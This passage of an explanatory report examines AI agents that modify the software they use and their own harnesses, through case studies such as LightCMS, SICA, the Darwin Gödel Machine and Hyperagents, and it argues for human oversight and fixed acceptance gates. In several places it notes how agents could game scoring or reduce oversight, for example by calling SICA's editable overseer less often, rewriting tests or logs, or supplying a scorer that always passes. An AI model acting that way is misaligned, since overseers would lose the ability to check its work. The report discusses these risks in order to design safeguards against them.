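# AI agents that use and then modify their own software: human oversight of the improvement loop

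## What an AI agent runs on and how its software gets changed

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to work towards a goal. For example, it opens a file, runs a command, reads the result and picks the next step. Many companies use agents to write and repair software, and some agents now also work on the programs that agents depend on. One agent uses a piece of software and reports its faults, another changes the source code, the new version is tested, and the first agent goes back to work with it. This repeated cycle is an improvement loop.

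Programmers have long fixed software in response to users' complaints. In an improvement loop, agents can report the problems, fix them, and sometimes check the fixes, so it is unclear which decisions remain for a person.

### The model and the harness

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. On its own, a model only takes in text and puts out text. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for newcomers, it has no memory between calls and no loop. It can write a request to run a command, but other software has to run it.

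That other software is the harness, which supplies the model's context, tools, control flow and checks. Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands are harnesses. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses for *Harness Engineering*, which defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest of the eleven, Mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python and gives the model a single tool, the command line, while Claude Code provides 43 tools.

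*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides a harness into four parts. Barbaste and colleagues count seven subsystems, but four are enough to show which part a change affects. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* so that they could vary its pieces separately, and it contains an example of each part.

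- **Context and state** covers what the model gets to read at each step. A model without memory needs the history of the task again at every call, and that history soon outgrows the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. When the history passes one threshold, the harness replaces old, bulky tool outputs with short stubs. When it passes a higher one, the harness has the model summarise the oldest events.
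- **Control** covers how the work proceeds: how many turns the agent gets, when it moves from planning to doing, when it hands a subtask to another agent. It also covers getting stuck. If the model keeps issuing the same call with the same arguments, the harness inserts a reminder.
- **The action interface** turns the model's text into actions. The model writes that it wants to read a file or run a command, and the interface carries this out and hands back the result. A permission layer sorts each action into allow, ask or deny.
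- **Verification** checks the work, above all before the agent may stop. After every edit to a Python file, the harness looks for syntax errors and undefined names and adds what it finds to the result, so that the model can correct them at once.

A model and its harness are not entirely independent. Developers now train some leading models using particular harnesses, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out, so a model may work best in the harness it was trained with.

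Changing the harness can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, kept the model fixed and limited it to a small context window of 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 tasks. But Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three finished harnesses and found that swapping one harness for another changed about as many outcomes as running the same one twice. The exceptions depended on the model. The harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 percentage points below the other two with one model, and 14 points above one of them with another.

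Fixing an obvious fault in a harness, such as a context that overflows, probably helps a lot, but mature products probably have few such faults left. Further work on them can even make them worse. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code on 50 tasks with the model held fixed. It found no statistically significant gain in tasks solved, while the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Frequent changes are therefore poor evidence of improvement, whoever makes them.

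### The path of a code change

An ordinary code change starts with a fault report. The software's maintainers decide whether the report describes a real fault and whether to fix it, which can be hard. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests did not reproduce the problem. The engineers needed more than a week to find the cause of the forgetfulness. On 26 March they had released a change that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away. Instead, the reasoning was cleared at every turn from then on because of a bug in how the harness managed context, not a problem with the model's weights.

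Next somebody, traditionally an engineer, decides how to repair the fault and writes a patch, a set of lines to remove and lines to add. Automated tests that people have chosen then run on the patched program. On the code-hosting service GitHub, for example, a project's administrators can require certain checks to pass and a certain number of reviewers to approve a change before it joins the main version, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*.

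In human review, a person examines a proposed change before it goes in. Google requires review for almost every change and splits the decision into three approvals. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims, an owner of that part of the codebase confirms that the change belongs there, and someone qualified in the programming language confirms that the code follows the language's conventions. One reviewer often gives all three approvals. The author may act as owner and language expert but always needs another engineer's approval. Google considers catching errors a secondary benefit of review and cares more that other engineers will still understand the code years later.

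Merging adds the patch to the shared main version. GitHub can merge a change automatically once it meets all the conditions that administrators have set. By default, administrators can also bypass those conditions.

A careful team deploys a new version to its users gradually. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes sending a small share of the traffic to the new version first. If a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it receives but gets only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%. The team decides beforehand what to measure and how much deterioration to tolerate. A program can then compare the two versions and either continue the release, alert a person, or roll back to the previous version.

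Some rollbacks require a judgement that cannot be made from error rates. In early March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers to shorter waits.

So machines already did much of the work in this process before any agent wrote code, while people set the rules and judged each change. Human and automated checks are not reliable, even together. The faulty change of 26 March had passed several human and automated reviews, two kinds of tests and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff.

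### What the agents and checks in a loop are called

An operator agent uses a piece of software to do work and can report where the software fails. For example, an agent that books flights through an airline's booking program might report that the date field refuses 29 February 2028. A code agent reads and changes the software's source code. In this example, it would open the file behind the date field and correct the rule for leap years. Both agents may run on the same model.

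The evaluator decides whether the changed version is better. It can consist of tests, scoring code or a judge, and the judge can be a person or another model. A flight booking also serves as an example in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*: an agent may finish by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An evaluator that reads only the closing message cannot tell a booking from a false claim of one. (Engineers call the software that runs such tests an "evaluation harness", which is a different thing from the harness an agent works in.)

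An acceptance gate is a fixed condition that a change must meet before it replaces the current version. For the booking program, the condition might be that every booking that used to work still works and that a booking for 29 February 2028 now works too. Held-out tasks are test tasks kept out of the improvement loop, such as a hundred bookings that neither agent has seen. If the code agent has only added an exception for the one date in the fault report, the change will pass the gate, but a held-out booking for 29 February 2032 will fail.

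Real gates look much like this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had agents propose changes to their own harness and measured each change on two sets of tasks. The agent learned from its failures on the held-in set and never saw its attempts at the held-out set. Write Δ_in and Δ_ho for the change in the pass rate on each set. The gate accepts a proposal only if

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0, and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0.

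Neither score may fall, and at least one must rise. The gate checks the held-out scores every round, so those tasks have some influence on which changes are accepted. Shah and Kathrotia were stricter in their own experiment, using 12 tasks to find faults, 8 for the gate, and another 40 that they kept out of the process until the end.

Their gate also capped the tokens per task and required that new code run. It evaluated four proposed edits, one for each part of the harness, and accepted three. These shortened old observations, showed files in smaller pieces, and stopped the agent from finishing before its edited files compiled and a test had run. The gate rejected the fourth edit, which raised the limit on turns from 12 to 18. That edit improved the score on the 12 tasks for finding faults, but it lowered the score on the gate's own tasks and pushed token use over the cap. With the three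 accepted edits, the agent solved 16 of the 40 held-out tasks, against 2 with the original harness. Forty tasks is a small sample and the original harness was very bare, so the size of the gain will not carry over to a mature product. The rejected edit is the more useful result, since anyone who looked only at the 12 tasks would have kept it.

### Three meanings of "self-improvement"

People use "self-improvement" for three different activities, and arguments about its dangers often go wrong because the speakers mean different ones.

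An agent can help change the software it uses while its own weights and control loop stay unchanged, as in the flight-booking example. Anthropic advises developers who write tools for agents to let an agent try the tools on realistic tasks, and then to have an agent help analyse the results and work out improvements. It did this with its internal tools for the messaging service Slack, and used held-out tasks to compare the human-written version with the one Claude had optimised.

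An agent can also change its own harness. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the same model did the tasks, looked for patterns in its failures and proposed edits to the harness, while its weights and the evaluator stayed fixed. With MiniMax M2.5, the pass rate on held-out command-line tasks rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. This kind of change overlaps with the previous kind, because a tool's description is part of what the model reads and so belongs to the harness, even when the tool is an outside program. But a change to the harness can affect everything the agent does afterwards, including how it makes the next change.

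To train a new model, a training program runs many attempts at tasks, scores them and uses the scores to update the weights. If agents do a growing share of that work, one generation of models helps to produce the next. Nobody can read an update to billions of weights line by line, as a reviewer can read a patch, but a developer can test the new model and go back to the old one.

The rest of this report mainly covers changes to the software agents use and to their own harnesses. It also covers training new models where the argument about loss of control depends on it.

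## How one agent's use of software becomes another agent's code change

In 2026 Jon Radoff, who runs the website Metavert, asked one AI agent what was wrong with the software it was using. He gave the answer to a second agent, which rewrote the software. His essay *Software, Heal Thyself* (Metavert, 2026) describes this complete improvement loop in enough detail to follow each step.

The software was LightCMS, a content management system (a program for editing and publishing a website). Radoff intended it for agents to operate. According to Metavert's *I Built a CMS for the Age of Agents*, he made the architectural decisions and Claude Code wrote the program. An agent runs the site by calling tools that each do one job, such as publishing a page. It accesses these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other programs.

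### The LightCMS case step by step

The operator agent was Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Over several sessions Radoff watched it manage his site and noticed wasted work. It sometimes needed three calls where one should have been enough, and it had to publish a page to see how it looked. Some edits also seemed to blank the site's theme (its colours, fonts and header), which Cowork then had to restore. So Radoff asked Cowork whether, based on its experience, it would like him to change anything about the tools.

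Cowork returned eight requests, ordered by how much trouble each problem had caused. The first was to fix the theme-clearing bug, which Cowork rated critical and blamed for 30–40% of the redundant calls in a typical session. The second was for a way to publish several pages at once, because Cowork was making five publishing calls in a row after every theme repair. It also asked for previews, a way to protect a good version of the theme, and search and replace within a single folder. Most of the requests were for missing features rather than bug fixes.

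Radoff turned the list into a prompt and gave it to Claude Code, which had access to the source code. In one session Claude Code implemented all eight requests and some extras, increasing the number of tools from 41 to 54. Radoff deployed the new version, reconnected Cowork and asked it to check the changes. Cowork created a temporary page, edited it, looked for side effects on the theme, tried the new preview and cleaned up. It reported that the bug was gone and that a job which used to take three calls now took one. In a later session Cowork published two updated pages with a single call.

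Radoff writes that no human wrote a line of code or triaged a single bug. But he made a decision at every step:

1. He asked Cowork for suggestions. Nothing in the software prompted it to complain.
2. He read the eight requests and chose to pass them on.
3. He chose which agent would make the changes and gave it the list.
4. He decided to deploy the result.
5. He asked Cowork to verify the new version, and he trusted its report.

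Radoff reviewed the requests, but he does not mention reading the new code, which is what human review usually covers. Cowork ran its checks after the deployment, so they could not have kept a bad change from being deployed. He expects to automate more of these steps as his trust in the agents grows.

### Why the agent that built the software missed the bug

Radoff had earlier asked Claude Code for its own suggestions. Both agents suggested batch operations, previews and better tool descriptions. Only Claude Code proposed webhooks, which are automatic messages sent to other programs when something on the site changes. It did not mention the theme bug.

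Radoff attributes the difference to two kinds of knowledge. Operational knowledge, which he calls "experiential", comes from running the software and includes which steps fail, how often, and how much extra work the workarounds take. Architectural knowledge comes from the source code and includes how the parts fit together and what a change would affect. Claude Code had built LightCMS but had never run a live site with it.

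Metavert's *LightCMS Version History* lists a theme repair in release 2.1.0, which also added the 13 tools. From then on, the server rebuilt the file holding the site's colours and fonts every time it started, so a restart no longer left the pages unstyled. The fault was probably hard to find by reading code, because it came from the order of events on a live server, and each piece of code may have looked correct on its own. The project's automated tests, which exercised 86% of the code by release 1.2.0, had not caught it.

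Radoff's question may also have mattered. He asked Claude Code how to improve the interface for agents, which gave it little reason to look for bugs. Its failure to report this one is weak evidence that it could not have found it.

Cowork could draw only on what its harness gave it to read, mainly the record of its earlier actions. Repeated theme repairs stand out in such a record, which is a simpler explanation than Radoff's claim that the operator agent knows what is painful "because it feels the pain". An agent with the source code could have read the same record. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025) recommends a method in which Claude Code works from such records, the transcripts of test runs.

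Transcripts can also reveal problems that an agent would not report, even if asked carefully, because it has not noticed them. Anthropic warns that what agents omit from their feedback is often more important than what they include. When Anthropic launched Claude's web search tool, Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which made the results worse. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description.

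### How far to trust the LightCMS account

Everything known about this loop comes from Radoff, who built the product and promotes it. He found the later session "noticeably faster and cleaner", but he gives no log and doesn't compare the number of calls before and after on similar work.

The bug's reported effect also grows as the story is repeated. Cowork estimated that the bug caused 30–40% of the *redundant* calls. The essay ends by describing a bug that wastes 40% of the agent's calls, and Metavert's *Self-Improving Software* says the redundant calls "tripled session costs". These claims are very different. If a fifth of all calls were redundant, for example, Cowork's estimate would come to 6–8% of all calls.

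The version history does not quite match the essay either. Radoff describes page edits that reset the theme, but the repair in release 2.1.0 concerns restarts, and no entry describes a reset caused by an edit. Release 2.6.0 later fixed a tool that returned empty text when an agent read the theme. If that fault was already present during Cowork's sessions, Cowork may sometimes have seen a blank theme when the real one was intact, and so noticed a real fault but misidentified its cause.

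Some of the new features had faults. One of the 13 new tools fetched a file from any web address and stored it on the site. LightCMS did not block addresses inside private networks until release 2.5.0, so an attacker could have used them to reach systems closed to the public. Cowork had asked for search and replace within one folder because replacing text across the whole site seemed risky. But until release 3.1.0, a replacement limited to the folder "/blog" also matched pages in "/blog-old". Cowork had reported that all the new tools worked, and they probably did for the jobs it tried.

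### A controlled experiment with an agent's complaints

In *HARNESS COMPASS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar loop under controlled conditions. Their operator agent repairs faults in Python projects and reports problems with its own harness, which another agent then edits. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults that people have checked. The loop used 50 of them as its search set, and the other 450 were held out. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4. The harness started with only a command-line tool and a short prompt.

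After each round, the system collects feedback on every failed task in four steps:

1. **Blind report.** The model reads the record of the attempt without learning the result. It describes where the harness got in its way and which features it lacked. Hiding the result makes it harder for the model to invent an explanation for a failure it already knows about.
2. **Hindsight report.** The model learns the result and names a cause: the harness, its own reasoning, an ambiguous task or the environment.
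3. **Reconciliation.** The model combines the two reports and notes how far they agree.
4. **Check against the record.** A separate call to the model drops every complaint about an existing feature that the record does not support. A missing feature cannot appear in the record, so a request for one survives only if the record shows a gap that it would plausibly have filled.

A fixed procedure then groups the surviving items and gives each group a confidence score based on how many tasks the group affects and how well the reports agree. The editing agent receives the groups as supplementary evidence, with instructions to trust the record of actions if the two conflict.

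The editing agent must also follow a rule that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call the generalization gate. No edit may mention a particular task or test, or a private function from the project under repair, and every edit must be useful on unfamiliar tasks. The rule is part of the agent's instructions, so applying it depends on a model's judgement, unlike an acceptance gate that compares scores.

In the full system, two editing agents work in parallel. One changes only code, such as the tools, while the other changes only text, such as the prompt and the tool descriptions. A merging step starts from the higher-scoring version and adds edits from the other version that seem to help independently. It leaves out doubtful edits and deletes instructions that repeat what the code already enforces.

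The researchers added the parts one at a time to see what each contributed. Each row of this table includes everything in the rows above it.

| Version | Search set (50 tasks) | Held-out tasks (450) | Rounds of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% | 0 |
| With the generalization gate | 62.0% | 58.4% | 2 |
| With agent feedback | 66.0% | 55.8% | 12 |
| With the merging step | 66.0% | 60.4% | 5 |

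Adding the agent's complaints raised the score from 62% to 66% on the tasks that had produced the complaints, but lowered it from 58.4% to 55.8% on the held-out tasks. The merging step then raised the held-out score to 60.4%.

The differences are small for the number of attempts. With two attempts per task, the gain on the search set is 4 successes in 100 attempts, and the loss on the held-out tasks is about 23 in 900. Treating the attempts as independent gives standard errors of roughly 7 and 2.3 percentage points, so chance could account for either difference. The later rise from 55.8% to 60.4% is about twice its standard error, so it is somewhat more convincing.

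There is also no version with the merging step but no feedback, so it is unclear whether the complaints contributed anything to the final 60.4%. The gate had already brought the held-out score to 58.4%, and the merging step alone might have added the last two points.

The whole procedure seems to work, at least from such a bare starting point. An earlier method called AHE, which edits a harness without such reports, reached 54.7% on the held-out tasks after 20 rounds. The finished harness also raised the held-out score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that was not used to develop it, from 70.2% to 73.6%.

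The researchers argue that only the agent knows where it got stuck. But each report comes from a new call to the model, which reads the record of the attempt. The agent that analyses the failures runs on the same model and can read the same record, so the "first-person" reports probably contain no private information. They may still be useful, because asking what was hard to use can produce different answers from asking why a task failed.

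### Why a complaint is not a specification

A complaint describes what went wrong in one case, but a specification must cover what the software should do in every case, including those the agent hasn't encountered. To turn a complaint into a specification, somebody has to confirm that the fault is real, find its cause, work out which other cases it affects and consider what the fix might break.

Radoff used Cowork's list almost directly as a specification. HarnessCompass separately checks whether each complaint matches the record, but it still did worse on the held-out tasks after the complaints were added. If that drop is real, it is probably because an accurate complaint can still reflect the peculiarities of 50 tasks. The system also asks for reports only on failed tasks, so no report describes which features the successful attempts depended on, and an edit that fixes a failure can break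 something that worked.

The instructions to the editing agent include an example of a bad lesson and a good one. The bad lesson, which applies to only one task, is to make one branch of a program handle one more format. The good lesson, which might help in a project the agent has never seen, is to count how many other parts depend on a shared function when deciding whether to repair that function or only the place where the problem appeared.

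Requests from users also tend to make software larger. LightCMS went from 41 tools to 54 in one release, and Metavert's *LightCMS* now lists 128. The program has grown from roughly 5,000 to 50,000 lines of code. Radoff reports no request from Cowork to remove a tool. Yet Anthropic warns that too many tools, or tools that overlap, can distract agents from efficient strategies. This is one reason to value the merging step in HarnessCompass, which is instructed to look for redundant text because prompts had become bloated in earlier runs.

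An agent's complaints about its software are best used to decide where to look for problems. They are easy to collect and often specific, and in the LightCMS case they pointed to a problem that the builder had missed. Deciding what to change requires other evidence, including tests on tasks other than those that prompted the complaint.

### An agent that rewrote tool descriptions

In a simpler arrangement, the agent that runs into a problem also makes the change. In June 2025 Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system*, about a product in which several agents search for information at once. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the article's account of a tool-testing agent. Given a flawed MCP tool, this agent tried it dozens of times, found bugs and subtleties, and rewrote the tool's description so that other agents would avoid the same failures. Agents using the new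 description completed their tasks in 40% less time because they avoided most of the mistakes.

Here nobody had to turn a complaint into instructions for another agent. The possible damage was limited because the agent changed only a few sentences of text, not the program. A person can read a new description in a minute, but a bad one can still mislead every agent that relies on it.

The 40% figure measures time, not how many tasks the agents got right. It also comes from tools known to be flawed, so a good tool would probably gain less. A better description can also hide a fault in the code. If a date field rejects 29 February, a note telling agents to enter 1 March instead will stop the rejections, but some customers will get bookings for the wrong day until the code is fixed.

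### SapFix and the approval of each repair

Automatic repair is older than language-model agents. In 2018 Facebook was testing SapFix, a tool that wrote patches for crashes in its Android app. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* (Jia, Mao and Harman, 2018) describes the process. A program called Sapienz tested the app automatically and found crashes. Sapienz and a code-analysis tool called Infer then located the code responsible, and SapFix tried to repair it.

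For crashes that occurred often, SapFix undid all or part of the change that had introduced them. For more complex crashes, it used templates drawn from engineers' past repairs. If no template fitted, it made small changes to the statement that crashed until it found a possible solution. It usually generated several patches for each bug, then checked whether the program still compiled with each patch, whether the crash persisted, and whether new crashes appeared.

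SapFix sent each patch that passed to an engineer, then added it to the codebase if the engineer accepted it and abandoned it if not. SapFix could not put its own repairs into production. It was still a proof of concept at the time, and Facebook did not say how many patches engineers had accepted.

The newer loop handled broader changes than SapFix did, with fewer approvals of individual patches. The engineer at Facebook approved each repair, whereas Radoff approved a list of requests and later a release, with 13 new tools between the two decisions. SapFix's task was also easier, because nobody wants an app to crash and a test can show whether the crash has gone. A test can't settle some of Cowork's requests as easily, such as whether agents need another way to search and replace.

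LightCMS has since added a stricter process for pages that agents edit. Agents can work on a separate copy, and their changes reach the live site only after a person reviews and merges them. This process does not cover changes to LightCMS's own source code.

### The comparison with a living cell

Radoff compares his loop to autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined in the 1970s for systems that produce and maintain themselves. A cell, for example, makes enzymes that help build its membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes in. Radoff writes only that the loop "rhymes with" autopoiesis, and accepts that the software does not fully produce itself.

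The comparison to a living thing is right that LightCMS influences its own development, since the tools it offers affect which tasks are difficult for Cowork and therefore what Claude Code builds next. But this is ordinary feedback, which doesn't make a system alive. A thermostat also affects the temperature it responds to.

A cell makes its own production machinery, whereas LightCMS depends on other companies for Cowork, Claude Code, the models behind them and the servers they all need. LightCMS is more like a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that compiles its own source code. Programmers have had such compilers for decades.

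A cell also produces its own boundary, but Radoff set the boundary of the LightCMS loop by deciding which agent would work on the source code and when a new version would go live. LightCMS would have kept serving pages, bugs included, if he had never asked Cowork for its opinion, whereas a cell that stops maintaining itself dies. The loop ran because Radoff wanted a better tool, though he remarks that nobody designed either agent to produce the result.

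HarnessCompass comes closer, because the software being repaired is the harness that the operator agent runs on, and the procedure runs without human involvement between rounds. But the researchers supplied the model, the 50 tasks and the evaluator. The instructions for the merging step forbid any change to the model's settings or to the program that checks the answers.

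## Which parts of the software the agents may change

The editable scope of an improvement loop is the set of files, settings and procedures that its agents may change. In the LightCMS loop, it was the source code of one program. In HarnessCompass, it was the operator agent's harness, but not the model's settings or the program that checks the answers. Editable scope has roughly five levels, from the software the agents work on to the controls on the agents themselves. The examples in this table come from the flight-booking program.

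| What the agents may change | Example | What a person can still rely on as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The application | The leap-year rule in the date field | Both agents, the tests, the permissions and the logs |
| An agent's harness | How many turns the operator agent gets | The procedure for proposing changes, the tests, the permissions and the logs |
| The improvement procedure | How the code agent picks the next fault to repair | The tests, the permissions and the logs |
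| The evaluator | The list of bookings that must succeed | The permissions and the logs |
| Permissions and logs | Which files the code agent can open, and the record of its commands | Only what lies outside the software, such as the power switch |

A bad change to the application makes some bookings fail, and the tests may catch it. If agents can change the tests, last week's score and today's may measure different things. If they can change the logs, people may be unable to find out what happened.

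A loop can open these levels in any order. Programmers usually keep a program's tests in the same repository as its code, so an agent with permission to repair the application can often rewrite the evaluator too.

### Agents that edit their own harness

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let an agent edit its entire codebase. Their system, SICA, keeps an archive of every version of the agent with its test results. Each round has three steps:

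1. The newest version attempts a set of benchmarks (standard collections of test tasks), and the system stores the results.
2. The system picks the best version so far.
3. That version looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it into the code, which produces the next version.

The "best" version is the one with the highest utility U, which depends on the benchmark score s (between 0 and 1), the cost c in dollars and the time t in seconds:

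U = 0.5s + 0.25(1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300)).

An attempt that runs past 300 seconds gets only half its score, U. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA's success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. The rise was uneven, with a rate of 47% in round 9 and 27% in round 13. Much of the early gain came from faster file editing, which matters more under a five-minute limit than in ordinary use. The agent found little to improve on maths and science questions that the underlying model already answered well.

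Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave an agent similar freedom over its own Python code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead. It starts with one simple agent and repeats this cycle 80 times:

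1. The system draws a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection, and having many working children lowers it.
2. A fixed prompt asks for one general improvement, based on the parent's test logs.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, then more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores lower than its parent.

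SICA always builds on its best version, whereas the DGM also keeps weaker ones in case they lead to better ones. The line of versions leading to the DGM's best agent included two drops in score. The DGM's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also reached 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never worked on, so the gains were not specific to one benchmark. Progress soon levelled off when the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes.

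The DGM's agents could not change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the prompt used to request improvements. A person could therefore trace every version back to the first and compare the versions' scores.

Self-Harness, from a different group also led by a researcher named Zhang, allows much less. The agent can edit only one file, and only at declared points, such as the instructions for starting a task or the limit on tool use. Zhang and colleagues group failed attempts only if they match on three features: why the attempt failed the check, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the general habit behind the failure. Two timeouts with different causes therefore do not get the same remedy. The model then writes several small proposals, each with a record of the fault it targets, the part it edits, the expected effect and what it might break.

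The final harness beat the initial one in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The largest gain was from 44.4% to 85.0%, for the model GLM-5 on AppWorld, where an agent works across several apps. The smallest gain on held-out tasks, from 48.5% to 50.0%, was one extra success in 66 attempts. Improvement in all nine combinations is less surprising because the gate rejects any edit that lowers either score.

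The accepted edits are easy to read, and their narrow scope makes human review practical. One adds an instruction to create the required output file early. Another makes the harness interrupt the agent after 50 tool messages with an instruction to stop repeating the same failed approach.

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, objects that a list of permitted edits rules out mechanisms nobody thought of beforehand. In Xu's system, the agent can change, add or delete any file in its harness. An outer program checks that the edits stay inside the harness, that the new version can complete a trial run with a dummy model, and that the edits add no more than a set number of lines, which falls from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth. Xu added this limit because, in earlier runs without one, the agent had filled the harness with patterns that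 held only for individual tasks.

The models GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol started with a 49-line harness, gained about 5 percentage points on held-out tasks, and roughly matched the professional harnesses Claude Code and Codex. But none of Xu's checks uses the score, and the harness that the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for itself ended up worse than the original. A gate like the one in Self-Harness would probably have prevented that.

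The timing of a change also matters. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. A change like that can take effect before any gate has tested it or any person has read it.

### Agents that edit the improvement procedure

The DGM's agents write code both to solve benchmark tasks and to modify themselves. The DGM relies on this overlap, since progress on the benchmark then also makes the agents better at self-modification. Getting better at judging research papers, by contrast, does not make an agent better at editing its own program.

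*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent changes the program, including its own code. The meta agent's initial instruction is only to modify any part of the codebase. The system keeps the DGM's archive and a similar rule for choosing parents, but replaces the fixed prompt with whatever procedure the meta agent develops.

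On Polyglot this brought no advantage over the DGM. The other results were more interesting:

- **Paper review.** The agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. Accuracy rose from 0% to 71%, against 63% for a reviewer program that people had designed. The starting 0% only means that the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format.
- **Robotics.** The agent writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot during training. The result rose from 0.060 to 0.372, against 0.348 for a function that directly rewards the quantity being tested.
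- **Transfer to a new subject.** The researchers took programs from those runs and had them develop graders for Olympiad maths solutions. After 50 rounds the best graders reached 63% accuracy, while the original program produced graders that scored 0%.

In the maths experiment, moving only the meta agent to the new subject gave a gain of 62 percentage points, and moving only the task agent gave 10. The useful part was therefore the improvement procedure, which by then included a memory file and a tool for tracking scores across versions. This is fairly good evidence that agents can improve how they improve, but not that their progress accelerates. In runs of 200 rounds, the transferred programs reached 64% and programs starting from scratch reached 61%, a difference that chance could explain. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

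The evaluator, the task data, the model, the number of rounds and the choice of parents stayed out of the agents' reach. The rule for choosing parents gives each agent a weight

w = s / (1 + n), with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))),

where a is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores and n is the number of its working children. An agent that scores exactly m and has three children gets a weight of 0.125. One that scores 0.2 lower and has no children gets 0.119, so the system is almost as likely to build on it.

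In a separate experiment, the agents could also rewrite this rule, starting from random choice. Average performance was 0.491 with the agents' rules, 0.428 with random choice and 0.532 with the rule that people had designed. The differences were not statistically significant, so there is no evidence yet that letting agents rewrite the rule helps.

A part that agents cannot change may still have faults. The DGM's fixed prompt, which *Hyperagents* reprints, contains the benchmark's private tests. The agent never sees these tests while it solves a task, but information about them could reach its design through the suggested improvement. The DGM's good results on the second benchmark suggest that any such leak had little effect.

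If an agent can edit its improvement procedure, a person can still compare versions by their scores but no longer has a stable account of where the changes come from, because the procedure that produced the last change may not produce the next one. Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems could change faster than people can audit them.

### Where evaluators and controls came within reach

None of these systems was designed to give agents control over the evaluator, the permissions or the logs. However, SICA's editable code included parts of the evaluator and of the oversight.

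SICA's codebase included two of the benchmarks it was tested on, one on file editing and one on finding definitions in code. It also included the overseer, a model that checks on the running agent about every 30 seconds and can cancel its work if it gets stuck or strays from the task. Robeyns and colleagues count the overseer among their safety measures, but write that the oversight mechanisms were open to self-improvement. Because overseer calls cost money and U rewards low cost, a version that called the overseer less often would probably have had a slight advantage.

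In most of the DGM paper, agents may change only their own code, but the ethics statement gives the scope as that code "and evaluation harnesses". Taken literally, this would include the software that scores the agents. The wording is probably just loose, but it shows why a written scope needs file permissions to enforce it.

### The improvement loop as a constrained problem

Shah and Kathrotia write down what an improvement loop should achieve as an optimisation problem. Out of a set H of possible harnesses, the loop should find the harness h that maximises

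E[R(τ)], subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ B and G(h, h₀) = 1.

The symbols mean the following:

- **h** is the harness with all four of its parts. The model and its weights stay fixed.
- **τ** (tau) is the full record of one attempt at a task. The same harness can produce different records for the same task, because a model's output varies.
- **R(τ)** is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. A read-only program outside the harness decides which.
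- **E** is the average over all the tasks the harness might meet and all the ways an attempt might go, so E[R(τ)] is the success rate.
- **C(τ)** is the number of tokens the attempt used, and **B** is the budget for the average.
- **h₀** is the starting harness.
- **G** is the acceptance gate. It equals 1 if the changed code actually runs and the new harness does no worse than h₀ on a separate set of validation tasks. Otherwise it equals 0.

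The budget stops the loop from raising its success rate just by making attempts longer and longer. The gate is necessary because nobody can measure a harness's average performance over all possible tasks. In the loop, a harness is tested on only a small sample of tasks, and it can do well on them by memorising them.

The scoring program R has to be independent of the harness h. If a harness could include its own scoring program, it could use one that always returns 1 and reach a success rate of 100% without solving anything. No other harness could score higher, so finding the harness with the highest success rate would not show how well the agent works.

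Because the loop cannot in practice search every possible harness, it changes one part while holding the other three fixed. It keeps the change if it passes the gate, then moves on to the next part.

### A gated loop against an unrestricted rewrite

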